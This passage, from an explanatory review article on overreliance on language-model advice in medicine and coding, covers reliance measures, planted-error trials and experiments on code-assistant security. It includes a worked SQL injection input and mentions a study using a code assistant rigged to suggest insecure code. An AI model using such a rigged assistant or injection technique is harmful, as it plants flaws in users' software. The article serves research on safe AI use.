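# Evidence of overreliance on language model advice in coding, medicine and law

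## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong. For example, a computer mislabels an electrocardiogram as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a doctor believes the label and prescribes a blood thinner the patient does not need. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of this mistake in which clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

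The electrocardiogram software is an advisory system, meaning that its output takes effect only if a person acts on it. Many software developers, doctors and lawyers now use language models, programs that generate text in reply to a request, in the same way. Safety assessors often rate a system that only advises as less dangerous than one that acts, because they expect a person to catch its errors. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors.

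Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but people can also overrely because they lack time or knowledge. Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "overreliance" somewhat more broadly, to include handing over a task that the person should have kept.

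### Commission and omission

Automation researchers divide the errors that follow from overreliance into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 undergraduates at a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the gauges and the map. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who had it knew that it could fail and that the other instruments never did. On average they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 among students without the aid, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six. Their total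 score was still higher, at 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid helped on the other 88 events, where it was right.

Prescribing software leads to the same two errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students nine written patient cases, each including one drug that the patient should not have received. The software gave correct alerts in some cases and no alerts in others. In a third set, it gave no alert for the harmful drug and warned against a safe one. The program included a drug reference, and the students were told to double-check every alert against it.

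Students missed the harmful drug in 77.8% of cases when the software failed to flag it, but they also missed it in 49.1% of cases when they had no alerts. The fair measure of the software's effect is therefore the difference, 28.7 percentage points. The commission errors are easier to interpret because they were rare without alerts. Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases when the software warned against it, and in 7.4% when they had no alerts.

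Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed bad advice even after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, so failure to look things up does not explain all such errors. Telling people to "verify the output" may therefore help less than expected.

Errors of omission and commission are harder to separate with a chatbot because a single reply can lead to both. For example, if a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one and puts a wrong one at the top, a doctor may overlook the right diagnosis and accept the wrong one.

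### Why trust and frequent use are different things

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude, and point out that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the adviser's proposal is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general and turn down a particular proposal.

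People's opinion of an aid can differ greatly from how much they rely on it. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

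Frequent use is also a poor sign of overreliance. A developer who accepts five faulty code suggestions in a day has overrelied five times, while a colleague who accepts 95 sound ones has not overrelied at all. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same objection to studies that count only how often people agree with a system. They argue that if the system is accurate, someone who complies with everything will score well, and the score won't show whether that person can recognise a bad answer.

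People can overrely on a system without being careless. Schemmer and colleagues note that some errors have no pattern that a person could detect. If all of a system's errors were of that sort, and the system did better than the person on average, the person would get the most answers right by always following it. That policy may be sensible, but the person would accept every wrong answer, and nobody would be checking the system's advice.

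### The measures

Most measures of reliance require a person to answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or matched what they already thought.

The switch fraction, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju define it in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), looks only at cases in which the person and the system first disagreed:

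Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions in which the person first disagreed with the advice

For answers that are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, which gives the distance a person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 10% chance of a blood clot, the software estimates 50%, and the doctor then settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the doctor's first estimate.

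Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right. A switch fraction of 80% could describe a person who wisely corrected many mistakes or one who threw away many good answers. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements in two and proposed a separate measure for each half. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

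RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the two measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews were chosen so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Among participants who saw only the verdict, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR was 29.6%. They mostly kept their initial answers, whether right or wrong, so their main error was rejecting correct advice. Highlighting the words behind each verdict raised RAIR to 38.9% and barely changed RSR. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these patterns, because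 it stayed between 53% and 57% in both groups before and after the advice.

Average accuracy can rise while RSR is poor. In an invented example of this, a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the software's answer to each, and answers again.

| Doctor's first answer | Software's advice | Cases | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 |
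| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

The doctor improved from 70 right answers to 83. RAIR is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. RSR is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, because the doctor switched to the software's wrong answer in seven of the ten cases where the doctor was right at first and the software was wrong. The switch fraction is 27 ÷ 35, or about 77%, and it counts the 20 good changes and the seven bad ones together.

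This doctor was a poor safeguard, stopping only three of the software's 15 errors. The software alone would have scored 85, but with the doctor's review the score fell to 83. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern among dermatologists, whose average accuracy rose, with an RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%.

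Researchers disagree about how to count the last row of the table, the five cases in which the doctor was wrong from the start and the software gave the same wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that counts such cases as overreliance because the person ended up with the system's wrong answer. By that count, the doctor accepted 12 of 15 wrong answers, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the five cases because the advice may have changed nothing, which gives seven of ten, or 70%. The wider count is better for measuring how many errors get past the reviewer, and the narrower one for measuring how many errors the advice caused. Published acceptance rates can differ just because studies count these cases differently.

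All of these formulas assume one piece of advice that is either right or wrong, but chatbot advice often doesn't fit that description. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a person may question a model over many turns, keep one paragraph of its reply and discard the next, or use only its framing of the problem. Code may run correctly and still contain a security flaw. To report an acceptance rate in such cases, researchers must first decide what counts as one piece of advice, and they will not all use the same definition.

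### What each kind of evidence can show

Planted-error trials and studies in which people answer before and after seeing the advice can show how often people accept wrong advice. Access trials, field data and court records usually cannot, though each is useful for answering a different question.

An access trial compares people who may use an AI system with people who may not. It measures the net effect of having the tool, which is often what a hospital or software company most wants to know. Ibrahim and colleagues describe such comparisons of joint results as bypassing the measurement of overreliance. An access trial of the invented doctor would show 83 right answers with the software against 70 without it, a result that favors the software but hides the seven surrendered answers. A null result is just as ambiguous, because people could have ignored the tool or its help and harm could have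 cancelled out. Researchers can learn more by logging the system's advice to each person and checking it.

In a planted-error trial, researchers put known errors into the advice, with enough of them to measure how often people accept them or how much performance falls. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

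Such results show that expert readers can follow bad advice on a large scale. They do not show how many errors to expect in a clinic, because that also depends on how often a real system is wrong (the experimenters chose the rate of 12 in 40) and whether its errors resemble the planted ones. A planted-error trial also needs a comparison without advice, because people make many of the same mistakes unaided, as the prescribing study found.

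Before-and-after studies can use a system's natural errors, and they show which participants were right before seeing the advice, so only they supply RAIR and RSR in full. But a doctor who has just committed to an answer may defend it harder than one who reads the chatbot's reply first, as people often do in ordinary work, so these studies may understate overreliance. The choice of participants is another weakness, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, who had no professional training to draw on and no patients or clients to lose.

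It also matters whether researchers report the cases where the advice was wrong separately, because people's overall reliance can improve without them getting measurably better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved reliance overall by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

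Field data, such as records of which code suggestions developers kept, come from ordinary work and so have a realism that experiments lack. A company can easily count how many suggestions its developers accept, but this gives an acceptance rate for good and bad advice combined. Measuring how often developers accept wrong advice requires identifying the faulty suggestions, including those they rejected.

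Court records give the most certain proof that overreliance happened in a particular case. When a lawyer files a brief with a fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist, the error is indisputable and the judge may question the lawyer about how it got there. But court records can't be used to calculate how often overreliance happens, because they omit lawyers who caught an invented case before filing and lawyers whose invented cases no one noticed. Collections of press and public reports have the same gap. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, and found that reported cases of overreliance increased as the use of AI spread. The increase could come from more careless users, more users of any kind, or closer attention by journalists and courts, and it is impossible to tell which from the count.

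## The Stanford experiment on code assistants and security

In November 2022, four researchers at Stanford University posted the results of an early controlled experiment on whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. In the published version, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) concluded that participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

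Headlines about the study stressed its claim about security. Stanford's electrical engineering department announced it under a headline that linked reliance on AI to buggier code, and the security writer Bruce Schneier shared its abstract under the title *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*. The study's numbers support the security claim less firmly than the headlines suggest. The evidence about confidence is also thin, but it is more relevant to whether developers check an assistant's output.

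### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 54 people, mostly students at two large US universities, and paid each a $30 gift card. After removing those who quit or failed a short test of reading code, they had 47. They assigned people at random, with two-to-one odds of getting the assistant, so that they could watch more people using it. In the end, 33 participants had the assistant and 14 did not.

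The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model for writing code. Participants typed requests into a separate panel and could copy the replies into their programs, so the assistant only gave advice. Everyone, including the control group, could search the web, so the experiment compared the web alone with the web plus an assistant.

Participants had up to two hours for six short programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The researchers told them that the problems were security-related, but only one task stated a security requirement. The researchers later dropped the sixth task, which was to display a user's text in a browser window, because its wording was so vague that many participants just opened a pop-up message.

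Two raters judged whether each of the remaining programs worked and whether it was secure. Their agreement on security was good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.88 depending on the task (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the raters disagreed, three authors discussed the program and decided by majority. Two authors also watched the screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake, a process they acknowledge involves some subjective judgement. The authors do not report hiding from the raters which group each program came from.

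### Results on the five tasks

The table converts the percentages Perry and colleagues published into numbers of people. It omits programs that were partly secure, did not run, or used code whose security the raters could not determine.

| Task | Fully secure, assistant (of 33) | Fully secure, control (of 14) | Insecure, assistant (of 33) | Insecure, control (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
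| Signing a message | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
| Restricting a directory | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| Adding to a database | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) |
| Formatting a number in C | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) |

The result was clearest in the encryption task, where participants wrote one function to scramble a text with a secret key and another to restore it. About half of those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions, compared with two people in the control group (p = 0.017). If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1.7% of the time. Assistant users were also more likely to use trivial ciphers that offer almost no protection, such as swapping each letter for another (p = 0.018).

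Other encryption mistakes were subtler. One participant, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, received code that used a strong cipher but did not return the authentication tag, the piece of data that lets a recipient detect tampering. The researchers believe the participant assumed the tag was unnecessary because the code didn't return it.

In the signing task, participants wrote a function that attaches a digital signature to a message. Only one person with the assistant did this securely, compared with three in the much smaller control group (p = 0.039). The usual flaw was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant used. The documentation for such libraries often included warnings that they were insecure.

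However, this flaw was about as common without the assistant. The raters marked a signing function "partially secure" if weak randomness was its only flaw, and they gave that mark to 20 of the 33 assistant users (61%) and nine of the 14 controls (64%). The groups differed more in the number of programs that did not run or could not be rated, with 12 among assistant users and two among controls. This difference largely explains why the assistant group had fewer secure signing functions.

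Only the directory task had an explicit security requirement, which was to open no files outside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant often suggested checking whether the file's path began with "/safedir". But the path "/safedir/../private.txt" passes this check and leads outside the folder, because ".." means "go up one level". A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can also pass the check and lead outside. A secure program works out the file's true location first and then checks that.

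One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to make the function refuse files outside the folder. The assistant returned the faulty check, and the participant accepted it. Assistant users mishandled symbolic links significantly more often than the control group (p = 0.019). Among assistant users, 12% wrote fully secure solutions, compared with 29% of the control group. Perry and colleagues give no p-value for this difference, but the same kind of test on the counts gives about 0.17, so it could easily be due to chance.

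The C task, turning 7000000 into "7,000,000", was inconclusive. It took participants 31 minutes on average, more than twice as long as any other task, partly because the assistant often answered in the wrong programming language. Nobody copied its output directly. Assistant users more often failed to handle numbers too large for the space reserved for them, but fewer of their programs were insecure overall. Some had solved an easier version of the task, which left less room for mistakes. According to Perry and colleagues, an earlier C experiment, *Lost at C* by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, was also inconclusive on security.

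### Why working code can be insecure

The database task shows how a programmer can test a program, see it work and still miss a serious flaw. Participants had to write a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a table, using the database language SQL. These two simplified versions both do that:

```javascript
// String concatenation: insecure
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

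// Prepared statement: secure
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

The insecure version pastes the name straight into the command. If someone enters `Alice', 99) --` as the name and 20 as the age, the database receives this:

```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Alice', 99) --', 20)
```

The quotation mark after "Alice" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. It stores the age as 99 and ignores everything after the two dashes, which mark a comment. This is an SQL injection, and attackers use this method to read or delete data. The prepared statement sends the command and the values separately, so the database would store the entire input as a name.

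A programmer who tests both versions with "Alice" and 20 will see the right row each time. To see a difference, the programmer would have to try a hostile input, or at least a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe would break the insecure version. Someone who doesn't know about SQL injection has little reason to try either.

One participant asked the assistant for this function and copied the concatenated version it returned into the editor. Another participant, with 44 years of programming experience but no security class, did more checking on the signing task. The assistant's code failed at first because it didn't load a library it needed. The participant used the error messages to fix the problem, wrote tests and submitted the program when it passed them. The program still had the security flaw, because the participant had checked only whether it ran correctly.

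### Testing the headline claim

Perry and colleagues give inconsistent figures for SQL injection. In their text, they report that 36% of assistant users left this flaw in their programs, compared with 7% of the control group (one person), and they call the difference significant (p = 0.041). In their results table, the control group's figures add up to 21% (three people).

The 7% is probably left over from an earlier draft. The table also had 7% in the version that Perry and colleagues posted in 2022. They later revised some of their ratings, and other figures in the same paragraph changed to match, such as the share of the control group whose database program worked, which fell from 71% to 64%. The standard calculation gives the printed p-value of 0.041 if one control participant left the flaw in. If three did, the p-value is about 0.32, so the SQL result is no longer significant on the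 revised ratings.

The signing result is also fragile. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between one secure solution in 33 and three in 14. The encryption result is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02.

Perry and colleagues also ran a logistic regression for each task to estimate how the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, controlling for whether participants were students, whether they had taken a security class, and their years of programming experience. For this analysis, they counted partly secure answers as secure on some tasks and insecure on others, depending on how serious the flaws were.

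Encryption again had the strongest result, with p = 0.018. But running five regressions raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers used the stricter thresholds of the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. Encryption missed its threshold of 0.01, and the other four tasks, with p-values from 0.166 to 0.562, missed theirs by far more. After correction, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task.

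When the researchers pooled all five tasks, the effect just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056). Their estimate implies that the assistant reduced the odds of a secure answer by about 47%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. This interval may be too narrow, because each person contributed up to five answers and the researchers mention no adjustment for that. Someone who knows little about security will probably make mistakes on several tasks, so five answers from one person are less informative than five from different people.

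Even so, the assistant probably made code less secure on some of these tasks, by an unknown amount. A p-value of 0.056 is nearly as strong evidence as one of 0.049, and the control group had a higher share of fully secure answers on four of the five tasks. With 14 people in that group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. An abstract of *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls the code "less secure" without the word "significantly", which is more defensible.

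### The participants and the model

The small control group also makes individual results unstable. Each person in it counts for about seven percentage points, so rating two programs differently can change a result from 7% to 21%. But the groups were well matched in security training, which ten of the 33 assistant users and four of the 14 controls had received.

The study provides little evidence about professional developers. Only seven of the 47 participants were not students, and six of those had the assistant. With only one non-student in the control group, the study cannot compare professionals who had the assistant with those who did not. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that working developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code. The participants had a time limit and did not risk losing a job or customers. A company may also have code reviewers and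 automatic security scanners, which could catch a flaw that the developer missed.

The model, codex-davinci-002, is also obsolete. Participants sometimes got code in the language they wanted only after rewording the request, writing the first line of the function themselves or changing the settings. Developers in 2026 use far more capable systems, so the share of insecure programs in this experiment is a poor estimate of the share they would produce now. People's tendency to accept code that runs may have changed less. Developers may have learned to be more careful, or they may check less because the code is usually better.

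### What the study shows about confidence

After the tasks, participants rated how far they agreed that each of their answers was secure, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Assistant users gave higher average ratings than the control group on all five tasks.

The 2022 version also gives separate average ratings for people who wrote secure answers and those who wrote insecure ones. These averages predate the revised ratings, and some cover only a few people. The control group's rating for insecure database answers, for example, came from one person.

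| Task | Assistant, secure answer | Assistant, insecure answer | Control, secure answer | Control, insecure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing a message | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Restricting a directory | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Adding to a database | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Formatting a number in C | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

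In the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure answers on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. Among assistant users, this was true on only two tasks, and on the other three the people with insecure answers were more confident. Asking participants how sure they were would therefore have helped a little in judging the control group's code, but could have been misleading for assistant users.

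The database task is a partial exception to the overconfidence. Assistant users with insecure answers rated them 2.71, below the neutral point of 3, so on average they leaned towards doubting their code, but they still submitted it. Some may have lacked the knowledge to find the problem or the time to fix it.

Participants who had the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to write secure code. On every task, those who gave insecure answers trusted it more than those who gave secure ones. Average trust on the directory task was 4.0 for insecure answers and 1.5 for secure ones, and on the signing task it was 3.53 and 1.0. But only four assistant users fully secured the directory and only one wrote a fully secure signing function, so the low averages come from very few people.

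The cause of the pattern is also unclear. Trust may have led people to accept bad code, but participants gave these ratings after they had finished. Someone who knew enough to spot a flaw in the assistant's code would have written a better program and also trusted the assistant less. If knowledge explains both, telling people to be more suspicious would not help them much.

The researchers measured how much people changed the assistant's code by comparing each submitted program with the most similar code the assistant had produced for that person. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from the assistant's version, and the researchers suggest that writing secure code may require informed editing. That is plausible, but the 87% also includes answers from people who ignored the assistant and wrote the whole program themselves, since their code would differ substantially too.

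On the database task, people with security experience copied 6.7% of the assistant's output, compared with 25.3% for people without that experience. On the encryption task, the figures were 9.2% and 22.4%. There was almost no difference on the signing and directory tasks. Like most acceptance rates, these combine good and bad output, so they don't show whether experienced people were better at rejecting bad code.

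The screen recordings give more direct evidence of overreliance because they show people accepting faulty code from the assistant. The researchers traced SQL injection flaws to the assistant for 30% of the people who had it, and to other sources for 6%. For mistakes with symbolic links, the figures were 73% and 15%. But the researchers did not report how often people rejected faulty code, so the study cannot provide an acceptance rate for bad advice or an RSR.

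Perry and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences in confidence, and the same 47 people rated their code on all five tasks, so the consistent direction is weaker evidence than the same pattern across five separate experiments would be. Still, the assistant's users rated their code as more secure on every task, while the pooled results show almost no sign that it was. If that difference in ratings is real, the assistant gave people unjustified confidence, even if it did not make their code worse.

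## Later studies of developers using code assistants

Four other experiments, published between 2023 and 2026, did not find that people with a code assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall. In some comparisons, their code was slightly more secure. But participants left many flaws in their code with or without an assistant, and many participants believed their code was secure.

Coding agents, which write and run whole programs, give more reason for concern. A security scanner found more problems in code that agents wrote than in code that people wrote. But this evidence comes from records of ordinary work, so it is harder to interpret than an experiment.

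### Two early experiments with contrary results

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 people, nearly all of them computer science students, two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory often become security flaws. Half had an assistant built on OpenAI's code-cushman-001 model, which suggested a few lines at a time as they typed. Three of the researchers then read the programs together and marked the security bugs, without knowing which group each program came from.

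To find out whether the assistant did harm, the researchers used a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that two groups have the same rate of bugs. If the result is not significant, the groups may still differ, because the study may be too small to detect the difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the assisted group is worse by more than a chosen margin, which Sandoval and colleagues set at 10%:

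Assumption to reject: assisted group's bug rate > 1.10 × control group's bug rate

Conclusion if the data reject it: assisted group's bug rate < 1.10 × control group's bug rate

If the control group left 10 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, for example, rejecting the assumption would mean that the assisted group left fewer than 11.

Among functions that compiled, Sandoval and colleagues could reject an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, they narrowly failed to do so (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group's average was 22% lower. The second result matters more in practice, because programmers are more likely to use code that passes its tests. The researchers took the 10% margin from medical research and acknowledged that any such choice is subjective. They also concluded that language models "do not introduce new security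 risks", but a test that allows a 10% increase cannot establish that.

The result also depends on how the bug rate is calculated. The assisted group left 2.21 severe bugs per compiled function and the control group left 2.09, a difference of about 6% in the opposite direction from the per-line average. The per-line average weights every student equally, while the per-function figure gives more weight to students who finished more functions. Assisted students finished many more functions, so they also left more severe bugs in total, 451 against 290.

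The researchers traced 36% of the assisted group's bugs to the assistant's suggestions and 63% to code the students typed themselves. The students had typed 60% of the code, so the suggestions were about as buggy as their own work.

Sandoval and colleagues also recorded how often students accepted suggestions containing one type of bug. The bug arises when a program stores the memory location of an item's name instead of copying the name, which may later disappear from that location. The final programs of 24 assisted students contained the bug, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. Together, these 24 students received 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53, or 23%. Such counts of rejected bad advice are rare, but this one leaves out students who avoided the bug entirely, and the assistant could repeat the same faulty line until a student accepted it.

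*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that works inside a programmer's text editor. Each of the 25 participants, 23 of whom were students, solved one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. The problems were writing a sign-in function and processing a file of transactions. The researchers scored each working solution from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it had none of the flaws on their list.

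Asare and colleagues found that Copilot made almost no difference overall. The average score was 65.2 with it and 66.3 without it. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it. People with Copilot did write more secure solutions to the harder problem, but this result is tentative because the researchers realised that the problems differed in difficulty only after the study had begun, and no more than 20 people produced a working solution to either one.

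### Freelancers using free and paid versions of Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a much larger experiment. They hired developers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and analysed 159 of them in three groups of 53. One group had no AI, one had the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and one had the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to use Python to write part of a website where people could register, log in and manage a list of links, and to pay attention to security.

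Programs earned one point for each of five common flaws they avoided. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The table gives the percentage of working programs that had each flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
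| Cross-site scripting (a user's input can run as code in a browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site can send requests in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Jost and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how each version of Gemini changed the odds of avoiding a flaw, controlling for experience, workload and confidence in one's security skills. The estimated odds were 54% higher with the paid version than without AI (p = 0.025), which, taken alone, would be a statistically significant benefit.

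But comparing three groups raises the chance of a false positive, as running five regressions did in the Stanford study. Jost and colleagues therefore tested whether scores differed among the three groups at all. The test statistic was 5.12 (p = 0.077), below the 5.99 needed for significance. They also compared the groups in pairs with Tukey's method, which keeps the chance of any false positive across all three comparisons at 5%. This raised the p-value for paid Gemini against no AI from 0.025 to 0.065.

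The study therefore does not settle whether Gemini helped, although the estimates suggest a benefit and there is no sign of overall harm. The researchers report that paid Gemini raised the chance of avoiding a flaw by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 14.9. This interval cannot be right if p is about 0.06, because it would then have to include zero.

The clearest improvement was in password storage. Jost and colleagues did not test each flaw separately, but Fisher's exact test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.01 for Gemini users compared with the control group. Some participants said Gemini had helped them choose a method of hashing, which scrambles passwords so that a thief cannot easily read them. Others had to catch its mistakes, including one developer with the paid version who noticed that its first replies stored passwords as plain text.

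Excluding participants could have affected the results. The researchers removed seven people from the control group for using AI, and 23 from the Gemini groups for not using their assigned version. They then left out programs that didn't work, which excluded 12 of the 53 people with free Gemini but only three of the 53 with the paid version. If weaker programmers were more likely to submit broken code, these exclusions would have made the free group look better than it was.

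Jost and colleagues stress that programming experience improved security and that Gemini could not replace it. They first report that an increase of one standard deviation in experience raises the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43%, but they give 23% later in the same paragraph and in their results table. Both estimates are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is clear. The correlation between experience and score was weak, though, at 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. People with previous security experience scored no better than those without it.

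### Professionals using Copilot for security code

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks that developers often get wrong. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail account with the owner's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without it, so each task was done by 22 people with Copilot and 22 without. All 44 knew that the researchers would assess security.

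Copilot helped people write code that worked. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it (p = 0.007), and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without it. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it.

Copilot made no significant difference to security, and nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task. On the connection task, 18 people with Copilot and 19 without it either used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify a version. None of the 44 programs checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have posed as the server. On the Gmail task, every program the researchers assessed lacked the same three protections against impersonation and stolen authorisation codes.

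When everyone fails the same checks, researchers cannot tell whether an assistant makes people better or worse at them. The study is therefore weak evidence that Copilot has no general effect on security, but stronger evidence that help with getting code to work does not automatically make the code secure.

Only seven developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any certificate, including a forged one. Copilot corrected the mistake when the developer asked it to check the code again for security. The other developer asked for a security review and received sound advice about storing credentials but did not act on it, which is an example of underreliance.

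To see what would have happened if more people had asked about security, the researchers took the 38 Copilot conversations still available and added a request to improve the code according to security best practices. On the connection task, Copilot fixed the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave some advice about storing secrets but never mentioned the three missing protections. A developer who asked for a review would have caught some flaws, but would have missed others by treating the reply as a complete list.

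These experiments are access trials, so they provide little evidence of how often developers accept bad suggestions. Jost and colleagues describe a more direct test by Oh and colleagues, a laboratory experiment with 30 professional developers. Those who used a poisoned tool, one rigged to suggest insecure code, were more likely to write insecure code. This planted-error trial shows that professionals can accept bad suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often they do so with an ordinary assistant.

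### Security problems in code from agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and test its own work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of how developers use these agents in practice. The dataset, first released in April 2026 and updated in September, covers almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public code repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

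The records show which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project). Programmers call this vibe coding. In another 25%, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining existing code. In the rest, both wrote some of the committed code.

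To compare security, the researchers ran an automated scanner called Semgrep on each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings:

Rate = new warnings in the files that the commit changed ÷ lines that the commit added × 1,000

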